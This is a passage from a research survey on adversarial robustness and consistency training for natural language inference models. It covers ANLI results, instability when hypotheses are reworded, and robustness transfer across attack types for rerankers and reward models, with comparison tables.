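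The gains from imitation could also come from learning to guess labels from the hypothesis alone. A generator that imitates human attackers could reproduce habits that reveal the labels. Nie and colleagues' hypothesis-only RoBERTa, which had trained on all three rounds, did about as well on rounds 2 and 3 as the models that learned from DI and ICE. Testing the DI and ICE models with the premises removed would show how much this matters.

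As the classifier improved on the harder examples, it got worse on ordinary pairs. Its score on SNLI fell from 90% to 82% after training on the human attacks, and to 75% after adding ICE's pairs. This drop may be avoidable, since Nie and colleagues' BERT kept its 91.3% on SNLI when they trained it on the human attacks and the original data together.

The method also needs labeled data. With the DI generator trained on only 1,024 human attacks, the gains on the unseen rounds were still 4.0 and 6.7 points, but the classifier itself had trained on all 16,946 attacks.

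Even so, consistency rules are likely to bring only modest gains on ANLI, because many of its pairs depend on facts about the world, and a rule can only extend the model's existing predictions from one pair to another. Sinha and colleagues' set-up would be a good way to test this, with one more model trained with an inconsistency loss on the round 1 passages and a control trained for equally long without it.

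### Rewording the hypothesis

Rule-based training is more likely to help when the model already has the knowledge it needs but applies it inconsistently. In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) measured this inconsistency by taking pairs that an NLI model had labelled correctly and having a language model reword each hypothesis in five ways. They kept a rewording only if the same NLI model predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two people checked 100 of the rewordings and found 99% equivalent to the original.

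The table shows how often at least one of the five rewordings changed the model's answer, averaged over six models trained on MultiNLI:

| Test set | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 12.9% |
| SNLI | 16.5% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 41.3% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 48.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 48.2% |

The average for SNLI and ANLI together was 23.7%. Larger models were only slightly more stable on MultiNLI, where the rate was 13.8% for base DeBERTa and 11.5% for extra-large DeBERTa.

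The ANLI figures partly reflect guessing. These models scored only 27–39% on rounds 2 and 3, about what chance would give, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky and could easily change with the wording. The MultiNLI figure is more informative because accuracy there was around 90%.

Each of these changes breaks a consistency rule. If the premise entails the original hypothesis, and the original entails the reworded one, then by transitivity the premise must entail the reworded one too. By Rule 6 and symmetry, a contradiction must also remain a contradiction. A neutral answer must stay neutral because any other answer for the reworded hypothesis would also have to apply to the original.

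Rewording therefore looks like a good source of training pairs for the three-sentence rules, because the sentences are fluent, the "if" part holds by construction, and the model still fails fairly often. Arakelyan and colleagues only measured the problem, so we don't yet know whether training on these violations would fix it.

### Attacks that insert text

Training against one kind of attack may not protect against another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on three kinds of models that score text. Retrievers and rerankers rank search results, and reward models rate a language model's answers. None of these is an NLI model, but one of the training losses is very similar to the 2018 inconsistency loss. This loss adds a penalty whenever an altered text scores higher than the original, and it needs no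 label for the altered text.

The researchers trained models against small random edits to letters and words, replacements chosen with the model's gradient (HotFlip), small changes to the embeddings (PGD), or inserted sentences. They then attacked each model in several ways. These are some results for the reranker:

| Training | Average edits needed, random-edit attack | Success rate of inserting an unrelated sentence |
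|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 270 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 202 | 21.8% |
| PGD | 168 | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 0.2% |
| All four | 273 | 0.3% |

Training on edits made the reranker much harder to fool with further edits, but left it about as vulnerable to inserted sentences as before. The reverse was true of training on inserted text, although reward models trained this way also became more resistant to edits. Combining all four methods gave the best overall protection, and the reranker's average performance on its ordinary task rose slightly.

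For NLI, this suggests training on several sources of violations, such as swapped pairs, deleted phrases and reworded hypotheses, and holding out one kind of change for testing. It also suggests that protection against replaced words may not extend to the extra phrases in the stress tests.

### Which gains are comparable

The table lists some of the main results so far. The third column covers only the pairs or loss that each method adds, because all the models also trained on human-labelled data.

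| Method | Study | Labels used by the added training | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule loss, cBiLSTM | Minervini and Riedel | none | its own 100 worst violations, with swapped copies | 51.5% → 92.5% |
| Rule loss, BERT | Li and colleagues | none | MultiNLI | 84.0% → 84.2% |
| Smoothness loss, BERT | Pereira and colleagues | none | HANS | 55.4% → 62.5% |
| Generated pairs, BERT, starting from MultiNLI | Sadat and Caragea | from models | stress test, antonyms | 8.0% → 17.7% |
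| Generated pairs, BERT, starting from SNLI | Sadat and Caragea | from models | stress test, antonyms | 18.4% → 7.1% |
| Reversed passives, ESIM | *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* | from a program | reversed passives from the same program | 1.4% → 98.3% |
| TextFooler edits, BERT | Sinha and colleagues | copied from human attacks | ANLI, round 2 | 32.5% → 27.9% |
| ICE, BERT | Sinha and colleagues | human labels guide the generator | ANLI, round 2 | 32.5% → 43.4% |

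Li and colleagues' comparison has a proper control, but it uses ordinary test pairs. The smoothness result is the best evidence here that a loss without labels can help on a hard test set, because Pereira and colleagues started from the same BERT model and the same labelled data, and had no part in building HANS. The two ANLI rows can also be compared, as long as the TextFooler run didn't fail.

The two largest gains are the least reliable measures of general robustness, because one was measured on test pairs taken from the original model's violations and the other on test pairs written by the same program that wrote the training pairs.

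Ranking the methods by the size of their gains makes no sense because the models start from different levels and the tests cover different faults. The table leaves out Kazoom and colleagues' 81% on ANLI because their starting score is very hard to reconcile with other work. That starting score would put a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model ahead of Grok 4.7.
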